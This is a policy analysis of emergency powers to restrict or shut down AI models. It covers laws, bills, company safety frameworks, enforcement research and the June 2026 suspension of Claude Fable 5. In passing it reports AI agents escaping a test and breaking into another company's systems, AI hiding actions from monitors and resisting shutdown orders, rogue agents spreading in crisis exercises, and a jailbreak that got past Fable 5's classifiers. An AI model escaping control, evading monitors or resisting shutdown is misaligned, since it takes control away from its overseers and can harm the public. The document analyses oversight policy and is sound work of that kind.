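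Under Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, a company must correct, temporarily suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. Officials can also require suspension, recall or reassessment "when necessary", without waiting for the company to fail to act. For systems already running when the law took effect, officials can act on a risk of serious harm during a transitional period, before any incident. This transitional trigger and South Korea's are the only two Perez found in the survey that depend on danger and do not rely on the regulated company's judgement.

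### Proposals in the United States

American law on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, relies more on reporting requirements than on orders. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act sets a general reporting deadline of 72 hours. Perez points out that neither law lets officials interrupt a model after they receive a report about it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary and has no provision for halting a system.

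California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown and to state in advance when they would do so. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Newsom revived the idea of a "kill switch" in an order to state agencies on 18 September 2026, after a series of incidents with rogue AI.

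The state published the resulting recommendations on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists four main changes. The state would set minimum standards for all AI companies, require independent testing, and gain the power both to limit AI that designs its own successors and to order "an immediate shutdown in an emergency". Companies would also have to prepare verified procedures for containing a dangerous model and shutting it down.

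The list of recommendations does not define an emergency, mention orders short of shutdown or say when a court would review an order. Legislators would have to decide all three, because the recommendations are not yet a bill. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

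Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, and it went to a subcommittee. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose computing power cost more than $100 million, and that offer the system to others through a hosted or similar service. These companies would have to be able to stop the model producing output, end all access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

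The bill has one trigger for companies' graduated measures and another for government orders. The secretary of homeland security would have to consider requiring companies to prepare graduated measures, including slowing the model, disabling a capability and moving customers to an earlier version, for use when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of a covered incident. But the secretary could order a company to act only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", which suggests that the secretary could act earlier than the bill allows.

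When officials could use the power would depend on the kind of danger. They could act before anyone was hurt if an AI system hid its actions from a monitor, interfered with a lawful order to shut it down, or pursued a goal that nobody intended. The remaining category of covered incidents is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. If a model gave a terrorist usable instructions for a biological weapon, the secretary would probably have to wait for the attack before acting.

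The bill might not cover even the event its supporters cited, because it excludes events during structured testing. Two days before they introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in an internal test had escaped and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A government lawyer could argue that the test stopped being controlled when the agents reached the internet, but legislators could remove the doubt by saying so in the bill.

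After an incident, the secretary could order anything from suspending one account to a full shutdown, without first trying a milder measure, as long as the response was "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would remain in force meanwhile. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. Disobeying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. For a company with annual revenue of $30 billion, the AI Act's maximum fine for ignoring a Commission request would equal 45 days of that penalty at the maximum rate.

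The table sets out the main provisions.

| Provision and status | Who acts | Trigger | Measures short of full shutdown | Can the severest measure come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 (in force) | European Commission | Measure is necessary and appropriate | Compliance, risk reduction, restricted availability | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 (enacted) | National authority | System breaks the rules and presents a risk | Correction, restricted availability | Authority can demand it first, but impose it only if the company fails to act |
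| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) (enacted) | Organisation using the system | Reason to think that use may create a risk | Suspension of its own use | Not applicable |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 51(3) (in force) | Court, at a regulator's request | Continuing infringement, serious harm and a crime threatening life or safety | Orders, fines, action plan | No |
| China's generative AI rules (in force) | Regulators | Refusal to correct, or serious circumstances | Warning, public criticism, order to correct | Yes, in serious cases |
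| South Korea's informatization law (in force) | Head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | None listed | Yes |
| Vietnam's AI law (in force) | State agency | Serious incident | Reassessment | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act (introduced) | US secretary of homeland security | Covered incident has occurred | Suspending accounts or uses, other proportionate action | Yes, if proportionate |
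| California's proposals (recommended) | State of California | Undefined emergency | None in the published list | Yes |

Most of these provisions let officials go straight to a severe measure when the danger justifies it. The Digital Services Act forces regulators to escalate slowly, but AI laws in general do not. A more common problem is that the power begins too late or that nobody has the job of using it.

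### Objections to emergency powers

Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that the American proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would switch off and what would justify it. The federal bill specifies who would give the order and part of what would be switched off, but its grounds for a shutdown are very broad in places. Under a literal reading, a large model that pursued an unintended goal while sorting someone's email would be in a "loss-of-control scenario". The proportionality requirement would then be the main protection against an excessive order.

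Another objection is that businesses that rely on a model might not be able to keep operating after an order, a worry reported in TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Under the bill, the secretary would have to consider backup systems, earlier versions and the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. Perez would go further and require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service without AI. That would protect patients and customers, and make a shutdown more credible because it would do less damage.

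Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*, reports that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face publicly disparaged SB 1047, and that critics called the bill a threat to innovation and some of its requirements technically infeasible. Infeasibility is a serious objection to any duty to recall downloaded weights, but a weaker one to SB 1047's shutdown requirement, which covered only models and derivatives that the developer still controlled.

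A government might also misuse the power. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, so the risk is real even if that ruling is overturned on appeal. Anthropic has accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Supporters of a public power to issue emergency orders usually argue that, without it, the decision is left to companies that profit from keeping a model in service. Newsom compares this to letting the fox guard the henhouse. This is a good argument for a public power, but not for an unlimited one. Perez proposes that every emergency order state its reasons, identify the activity it stops, specify the conditions for resuming service, and expire after a short period unless officials show that it is still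 necessary. Companies would also need a way to verify that an order was genuine, because an impostor could otherwise use a fake one to cut off a hospital's access to a model.

The AI Kill Switch Act provides for fast reconsideration and court review, but it sets no expiry date for orders and no conditions for resumption. A false alarm does less harm if the order lapses after a few days, so under the decision model, legislators who added an expiry date could justify letting officials act on weaker evidence. They could then replace the "has occurred" requirement with one of imminent danger, as in South Korea, without giving the secretary indefinite power over a company's product.

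Perez also makes the opposite criticism, that the proposals do not reach far enough. The federal bill covers the company that operates the AI system, but not the separate firms that may supply the servers, chips or electricity. An order to the original operator would have little effect on an AI agent that had copied itself to someone else's computers. The bill also does not specify the sequence in which to apply its measures.

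### What companies promise to do

Most large AI developers publish a safety framework, a policy on how they will handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from the research group SaferAI, scored twelve of these frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

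The scores measure written commitments, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests. The wording still matters because a promise can be credible only if outsiders can tell what was promised. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major actions like pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision. All the companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

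Perez examined four company policies, two of them newer than SaferAI's evaluation, and found little in them about stopping a model after release:

- Anthropic's policy of July 2026 promises to delay development and deployment "as needed" in two of three scenarios about its competitors. It does not address a model already running.
- Google DeepMind's policy of April 2026 has the company withhold a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It has no provision for stopping one after release.
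- OpenAI's policy of April 2025 promises to halt further development if a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability, until the company has specified adequate safeguards.
- Microsoft's general standard of 2022 comes closest to covering a model in service. If evidence at any time shows that a system is unfit for a purpose, the developer must stop advertising that use, fix the problem or discontinue the system.

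None of the four policies specifies in advance what would make the company withdraw a model from its users. Microsoft's standard has a trigger, but it leads to a choice of three responses, two of which keep the system available. The standard also requires developers to describe how they would turn off features or return to an earlier version, and how long each change would take to reach every user. That information would help anyone planning a graduated response, but describing a plan doesn't commit developers to using it.

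In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules and moved the model into isolated testing environments, but continued development. Its policy tied a halt to reaching the Critical level, so OpenAI could continue while it had evidence only that the model might have reached it. Supporters of graduated restrictions would count the partial response as a success, while opponents would ask whether OpenAI would have stopped development if it had not had that option.

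The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, covers models on the market. Companies that sign it promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "as necessary" if its risks are not acceptable. Each company defines acceptable risk for itself, so a loose definition would weaken the promise.

Companies have a legal reason to keep their triggers vague. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. A violation would be easy to prove if the company had promised to withdraw a model after a specific test result, but a company would hardly ever violate a promise to "consider" withdrawal. Legislators could remove this incentive by requiring every framework to contain a trigger for models in service.

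Some vagueness is also reasonable, because nobody can list every danger in advance and a company that knew the exact limit could keep its measurements just below it. A framework could still set fixed triggers for the dangers that developers already test for, such as help with biological weapons, and leave staff free to act sooner on anything else.

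## Experiments and statistical comparisons

Even a precise trigger works only if someone acts when the danger reaches it. An official may hesitate to withdraw a popular AI model, or may settle for a filter and lose interest in stronger measures. Researchers have studied both behaviours, but mostly in fields far from AI, such as probation, carbon taxes and trade embargoes.

### Why heavy penalties may go unused

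Economic models of law enforcement used to treat the size of a penalty and the chance of conviction as separate choices. In those models, a government could save money by checking rarely and punishing every offence as harshly as possible. Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, argued that the two depend on each other when courts convict only without reasonable doubt. A heavier penalty makes a wrongful conviction a worse mistake, so courts want stronger evidence and convict less often. Imposing the maximum penalty for every offence may therefore encourage crime.

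Suppose a regulator counts letting a guilty firm go as a loss of 10, and punishing an innocent firm as a loss equal to the penalty, F. It will punish when its confidence that the firm is guilty exceeds F/(F + 10). Suppose also that when a firm is guilty, the regulator's confidence based on the evidence is equally likely to fall anywhere between 40 and 95 per cent.

| Penalty | Confidence the regulator needs | Guilty firms it punishes | Expected penalty for a guilty firm |
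|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 82% | 8.2 |
| 40 | 80% | 27% | 10.9 |
| 90 | 90% | 9% | 8.2 |
| 190 | 95% | None | 0 |

A penalty of 90 deters no better than a penalty of 10, and a penalty of 190 does not deter at all. But this depends on how much the regulator fears letting a guilty firm go. If the regulator counted that mistake as a loss of 1,000, it would impose the penalty of 190 when it was only 16 per cent confident of the firm's guilt. Andreoni's argument therefore applies best to modest faults. An official who believes that an AI model could help cause mass deaths has a strong reason to act on weak evidence, however severe the measure.

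*The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (Feess, Schildberg-Hörisch and colleagues, 2015) reports a laboratory test of the argument. Some participants could commit an offence, and others decided whether to punish them. Each group could make its choices depend on what the other did, so the researchers could separate the punishers' reluctance from its effect on offenders. As the theory predicts, higher fines made people less willing to punish when guilt was uncertain, which weakened the fines' deterrent effect.

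In an earlier version of the paper, Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel reported that participants acting as judges worried far more about punishing the innocent than people interested only in their own earnings would have. Potential offenders also stole far less than such people would have. Moral feeling evidently affected both groups, but it may affect companies less.

The main threat to validity is the laboratory setting, where nobody lobbied or sued the judges and no lives depended on their decisions. Punishers may also behave differently when the offence has hurt them. Kristoffel Grechenig and colleagues found in 2010 that players who contributed to a shared fund punished each other extensively, even when the evidence was unreliable. A regulator under pressure from an angry public might behave more like these players than like the judges.

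These studies support the claim that a regulator overseeing an AI company will use a small sanction more readily than a large one when the evidence is uncertain and the possible harm is moderate. But the studies varied the size of a single penalty, so they cannot show whether a regulator with both a mild and a severe option would neglect the severe one.

### Swift, mild sanctions for people on probation

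In 2004 Steven Alm, a judge in Honolulu, began warning people on probation that every failed drug test or missed appointment would lead to a short jail stay almost immediately. Under ordinary probation, officers often let violations accumulate and then asked a judge to send the offender to prison for years. Alm's programme became known as HOPE (Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement).

In 2009, Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman reported a randomised trial of HOPE with 493 probationers. Over a year, police arrested 21 per cent of those in the programme for new crimes, compared with 47 per cent of those on ordinary probation. Judges revoked probation for 7 per cent of the HOPE group and 15 per cent of the others. Other states copied the programme.

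*Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2016) reports a later, larger trial that randomly assigned more than 1,500 probationers at four sites outside Hawaii to a version of HOPE or to probation as usual. HOPE did not significantly reduce arrests overall. At two sites, judges revoked probation more often in the HOPE group, and the programme also had to pay for drug tests and for serving warrants. Lattimore and colleagues concluded that HOPE would probably not both improve results and save money across large groups of probationers at moderate or high risk.

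Alm blamed differences in how the four sites ran the programme, although the evaluators thought the sites had followed the model closely. Ordinary probation may also have been stricter there than in Honolulu, leaving less room for improvement. The replication is a better guide than the original to what would happen elsewhere, because it had three times as many participants and did not depend on one committed judge.

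Even the Hawaiian result could not have shown that the sanctions worked because they were mild. HOPE combined a formal warning, frequent testing, quick hearings, short jail stays and treatment for those who needed it most, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The trial also compared quick, mild sanctions with slow, severe ones, and nobody in either trial received quick, severe sanctions.

A regulator could imitate HOPE most easily where a breach is as obvious as a failed drug test. For example, it could automatically fine an AI company a small amount each time the company missed a deadline for reporting an incident. It is usually much harder to establish whether a model is dangerous. Even with obvious breaches, the regulator would need to check often, and there is little reason, based on the replication, to expect a large improvement.

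### Graduated sanctions in a shared-resource game

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems without exhausting them. She recommended graduated sanctions, which become more severe with repeated violations. *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024) tested graduated sanctions in a laboratory game in which participants drew on a common resource and could punish one another. The study compared graduated sanctions with strict ones, and rules the experimenters imposed with rules the players chose.

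Graduated sanctions were more effective in the long term. The results only partly supported letting players choose the type of sanction. The experiment is better evidence for graduated sanctions than HOPE is, because the experimenters compared two ways of punishing without changing the whole system around them.

The main doubt is whether the result extends beyond a small group of equals who share the resource and punish each other. A regulator and a developer are not equals, and a developer can pass much of the harm on to the public. The advantage also appeared in the long term, so it helps only if an early violation does limited damage. A regulator could reasonably apply the result to repeated lapses in record-keeping, but applying it to a developer about to publish dangerous weights would be reckless, and that case is one of the exceptions to the enforcement pyramid.

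### When a small policy reduces support for a large one

There is more direct experimental evidence for false reassurance. In 2019, the behavioural scientists David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments on whether a cheap policy reduces support for an expensive one. The cheap policy was a "nudge", which steers people's choices without forbidding any of them. In most of the experiments, the nudge was to enrol electricity customers in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. The expensive policy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton, which would cut emissions far more.

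Participants imagined they were policymakers. In some experiments, one group could adopt only the tax while another could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In others, everyone considered both policies, but the researchers varied which came first. Some participants instead considered retirement saving, where the nudge was automatic enrolment in a workplace pension and the expensive policy was an expansion of the US social security tax.

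The table shows the share of participants who supported the expensive policy.

| Participants | Expensive policy | Offered alone or first | Offered with or after the nudge | Statistically significant fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 online | Carbon tax | 70% | 55% | Yes |
| 800 online, costs played down | Carbon tax | 72% | 63% | No |
| Same study, costs emphasised | Carbon tax | 46% | 38% | No |
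| 802 online, energy nudge | Carbon tax | 45% | 26% | Yes |
| Same study, pension nudge | Carbon tax | 44% | 44% | No |
| 1,208 online | Carbon tax | 61% | 43% | Yes |
| Same study | Social security tax | 59% | 41% | Yes |
| 641 policy graduates | Carbon tax | 76% | 59% | Yes |
| Same study | Social security tax | 64% | 54% | No |
| 757 online, in four groups | Carbon tax | 70% | 60% | No |

Support for the tax fell in all nine comparisons where the nudge addressed the same problem, and the fall was statistically significant in five. A pension nudge did not reduce support for a carbon tax, so people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

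Of the participants, the policy graduates most resemble the officials who would regulate AI. They were alumni of Carnegie Mellon University's public policy school, and 54 per cent had held a job in which they influenced policy. However, only 641 of the 4,455 alumni the researchers contacted finished the survey, and their choices had no consequences. The participants also didn't have to decide whether to adopt the tax after seeing the nudge fail, whereas a regulator might have to decide whether to adopt a stricter measure after seeing a filter fail.

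Participants generally rated the nudge at least as effective as the tax. In the decision model, this kind of overestimate makes a partial measure harmful. But even participants who knew the tax was more effective were less willing to adopt it when the nudge was available. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein suspected motivated reasoning: people exaggerate what a cheap solution can do because they want to avoid the expensive one. An executive whose company would lose millions from a shutdown has a much stronger motive to do this than an online volunteer.

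A fall in support for the severe measure can be justified, though. In the decision model's first example, a company that thought the danger 60 per cent likely was right to prefer the restriction to shutdown, if it had estimated the restriction's effectiveness correctly. In the experiments, people could have adopted both the nudge and the tax, and the nudge did so little that most of the reason for the tax remained. Giving up the tax was therefore harder to justify than replacing a shutdown with a good filter would be.

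### How the researchers removed the effect

In the last of their six experiments, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein gave some participants extra information before they chose. Support for the tax was 72 per cent among people told how little the nudge would reduce total emissions and 73 per cent among those told that the government could use the tax revenue to lower other taxes, compared with 60 per cent among those who considered the nudge without extra information. Neither message significantly changed support for the nudge.

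An AI regulator could use both kinds of information. It could require a company proposing a filter to tell decision-makers how many test attacks still get through. It could also make a shutdown less disruptive by requiring essential users to maintain a minimum service without AI, as Perez proposes. These remedies are easy enough to try, although the experiment shows only that they work on people making a hypothetical choice about climate policy.

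Asking about the tax first also kept support higher, at 70 per cent. The equivalent for AI would be to decide whether to shut a model down before considering any restriction, which could lead to too many shutdowns. In the example with a 60 per cent danger, an official who considered only shutdown would approve it and might never discover that a restriction was better. Giving officials accurate information about both options avoids this problem.

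### Studies that found little or no crowding-out

Other researchers have looked for the same kind of effect and often failed to find it. In 2017 Seth Werfel reported that reminding people of their own efforts to save energy reduced their support for government action on climate change. But Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber found in 2021 that drawing attention to people's own sustainable behaviour rarely reduced their support for climate policy and sometimes increased it. That year, Megan Austin and Benjamin Converse found little sign that learning about technologies for cooling the planet weakened people's commitment to cutting emissions.

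An earlier experiment by Christine Merk and colleagues, published in 2016, is especially useful because it measured what people did. It had more than 650 participants, and the researchers told some of them about a proposal to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Those participants did more to offset their own emissions than the others, apparently because the proposal alarmed them. They should have done less if the prospect of a technical fix made people complacent.

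These results do not directly contradict those of Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, because the participants faced different choices. Merk's participants learned about a technology that someone else might use, and then decided what to do themselves. The participants in the nudge experiments chose between a cheap and an expensive policy for the same problem, which is closer to a company's choice between a filter and a shutdown.

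Merk's experiment may be a better guide to how the public would react. If a company announces that it has blocked part of a model because the model can help with cyberattacks, some users may feel safer, while others may realise for the first time that it is dangerous. So opponents of partial measures cannot assume the announcement will always reduce pressure for a shutdown.

### Gradual and sudden economic sanctions

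*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) examined 174 cases, begun between 1914 and 2000, in which governments restricted trade, aid or finance to put pressure on other governments. It counted a case as a success if the government imposing the sanctions at least partly achieved its aim and the sanctions made a real contribution. About a third of cases met this standard. The book advised governments to "slam the hammer" at the start instead of tightening sanctions gradually.

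Hufbauer and colleagues' figures seem to support severe, fast sanctions. Excluding Iraq, an extreme case, successful sanctions cost the target country an average of 3.3 per cent of its national output, compared with 1.6 per cent for failed ones. Successful cases lasted 4.4 years on average, and failures lasted 8.4. The researchers argued that slow pressure gives the target time to find new suppliers, form alliances and rally its people, as North Vietnam did under gradual bombing.

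Neither comparison measures whether governments imposed sanctions gradually or at once. A government can impose light sanctions overnight or build up severe ones over several years. Failure also prolongs sanctions, because governments tend to lift them once the target gives in and keep them if it does not. Hufbauer and colleagues acknowledged that causation runs both ways. Cases in which another power helped the target lasted more than 13 years on average, but a long dispute also gives outside powers more time to start helping.

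Sanctions succeeded in 46 per cent of cases between countries with cordial relations, but in 19 per cent between antagonists. Disputes between former allies also tended to be short. A quick success against a friendly country may therefore be due more to the friendship than to the speed of the sanctions.

Broad sanctions had only a modest advantage. Governments that combined limits on finance, imports and exports succeeded in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 36 per cent for those that limited only finance and 25 per cent for those that limited only trade. Each group had 40 to 62 cases, so chance could account for the differences. In a more recent review of the research, CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, put the success rate at about 40 per cent for conventional sanctions and 20 per cent for most targeted ones, and recommended aiming for major, immediate damage.

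Selection is a further problem because some targets give in as soon as they receive a credible threat. Sanctions never begin in these cases, so researchers may not count them. Suppose governments threaten 100 countries with harsh sanctions and another 100 with mild ones. In the first group, 60 give in at once, and 8 of the remaining 40 give in after the sanctions begin. In the second group, 10 give in at once, and 27 of the remaining 90 give in after the sanctions begin. A researcher who counted only imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 20 per cent for harsh measures and 30 per cent for mild ones, although 68 countries gave in in the first group and 37 in the second.

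Selection can also exaggerate the benefits of severity, for instance if governments impose harsh sanctions only when they expect them to work. Hufbauer and colleagues' data include some threats, but their main statistical analysis leaves out 11 cases in which no sanctions followed.

Bapat and colleagues addressed this by studying threatened as well as imposed sanctions. According to a summary by PoliSciData, both threats and imposed sanctions succeeded more often when the target faced severe costs and when international institutions were involved. Other factors mattered at only one stage or under only some statistical assumptions. This strengthens the case for severe sanctions, but it doesn't establish that governments should impose them suddenly.

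Robert Pape also questioned the success rate, arguing in 1997 that only 5 of the 115 cases in an earlier edition of the book were real successes. Another researcher reanalysed the earlier data with a different method and found that most of the relationships behind the policy advice were not statistically significant.

The sanctions research is relevant to penalties meant to change an AI developer's behaviour. It gives regulators some reason to make those penalties costly and to end them once they stop working. It has little bearing on how far to restrict the model itself, because such a restriction does not depend on persuading anyone.

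### Experiments on AI shutdown decisions

No published experiment appears to have tested whether having a partial measure available changes how officials or executives decide whether to shut down an AI model. The closest evidence comes from studies of people switching off robots and from crisis exercises.

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (2018), 85 people talked to a small robot and then had the chance to switch it off. They were more likely to leave it on if it objected. Business Insider's *People in a new study struggled to turn off a robot* reports that 13 of the 43 people who heard the objection left the robot on. *It was Tragic* (2025) describes a 2007 experiment in which people hesitated more before switching off an intelligent, agreeable robot than one that was less intelligent and less agreeable. These experiments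 suggest that sympathy can delay a shutdown. But the robots posed no danger, participants could not restrict them without switching them off, and a regulator might never speak to the model it was withdrawing.

Crisis exercises involve more suitable people. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three that the research organisation RAND Europe and its partners ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers whose government had backed FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. A rival model with downloadable weights and few safeguards then appeared.

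The officials lost response time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and afterwards they wanted everyone to agree on escalation thresholds in advance. They also had to rely on the developer's account of its model's risks. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. Each of these problems could delay a mild restriction as well as a shutdown.

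For *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran four American exercises on a more extreme incident. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. In all four exercises, players doubted that the United States could shut down vulnerable systems on a large scale, and looked for ways to switch off only the riskiest. They favoured more aggressive action when they were unsure whether further attacks were coming.

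Supporters of graduated restriction can point out that players wanted targeted measures even in an emergency with many deaths. But the players wanted them partly because a wider shutdown seemed impossible, so we cannot tell from their choice what they would have done with a reliable shutdown system. They were also deciding what to do about machines that the agents might take over, which is different from deciding whether to withdraw a hosted model. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

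A full shutdown can also come too late. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* gives a participant's account of another exercise, in which the players agreed to unplug all the servers internationally after an AI system had clearly gone rogue. It took them a few months, by which time a copy was hiding on a few computers, and they concluded that they had lost. The organisers' assumptions about how fast AI can spread largely determined that outcome, so the exercise illustrates the risk of delay but doesn't measure it.

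None of these exercises had a comparison group. Researchers could add one by giving several hundred officials the same AI incident and randomly assigning half of them to choose between shutting the model down and doing nothing, while the other half could also restrict it. They could vary the strength of the evidence to find out when officials used the restriction instead of doing nothing and when they used it instead of a shutdown. If some officials also received an accurate estimate of how much danger the restriction removed, the researchers could distinguish false reassurance from a sensible preference for the less disruptive measure.

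## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

The exercises involved fictional models, but in June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an order about two real ones, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both from all users within hours. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, describe the order as the US government's first explicit limit on the release of a frontier model. Fable 5 was out of service for nearly three weeks.

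### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Only a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing could use it, for defensive computer security. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic gave it classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous hacking work. When a classifier blocked a request, a weaker model answered instead. Fable 5 therefore launched with a partial measure in place, one that O'Brien and colleagues list as a limit on capabilities.

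According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Before the launch, American and British government testers, private organisations and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. None found a "universal jailbreak", a single method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, though Anthropic expected people to find narrower methods.

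Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found one that week. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday. In Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), officials say they consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings, then urged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw the model while the company and the government dealt with the flaw. Amodei took part in three calls and asked for more time and information, but made no commitment. One official called the order a last resort after "begging them for hours".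 People close to Anthropic deny any begging. In Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an Anthropic source says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and provided no details of the threat.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own employees. Reuters, which saw the letter, reports in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that Lutnick cited a risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries obtaining the models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to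 Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users' access to both models by about 10 p.m. Its other models stayed available.

In both accounts, the government demanded withdrawal before it issued the order, and Anthropic did not agree. If the 90 minutes began at 1 p.m., Lutnick's letter arrived nearly three hours after the deadline. The accounts differ on whether officials really offered to cooperate and whether Anthropic had enough information to judge the threat. Four members of Congress from both parties put these questions to Lutnick on 18 June in a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by the office of Representative Sam Liccardo. They also asked what criteria he would use to lift the restriction.

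### How dangerous was the bypass?

David Sacks, an adviser to the president, made the government's case publicly. He argued that the bypass got past the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities, and that a flaw that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious by any definition (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Officials also told Politico that Amodei's refusal baffled them because they had heard him compare the technology's dangers to a nuclear bomb.

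Anthropic accepted that the bypass worked but considered it minor. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also reproduce the exploit demonstration.

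Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and believed she was the only outside expert who had. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she judged that the researchers had gotten the model to do ordinary defensive work, and that Anthropic could not block this without making the model worse at repairing software. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said in Axios's *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that only the Mythos models could turn such findings into fully autonomous attacks.

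Stamos organised an open letter against the order, which nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report, so their signatures are good evidence that defenders valued the models but weak evidence about the bypass.

Anthropic's comparison with other models matters most because it bears on what the shutdown could achieve. An attacker who could get the same help from GPT-5.5 that evening lost very little when Fable 5 went offline. The comparison does not rule out that someone could have developed the bypass into something worse. Officials had to judge that possibility on the Friday with Anthropic's assurances but without the full results, which the company published 18 days later.

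The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that nobody had raised this in the talks about the bypass. Another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. Some critics suspected a grudge, since the administration was already in court with Anthropic over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. Sacks denied any connection, though Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

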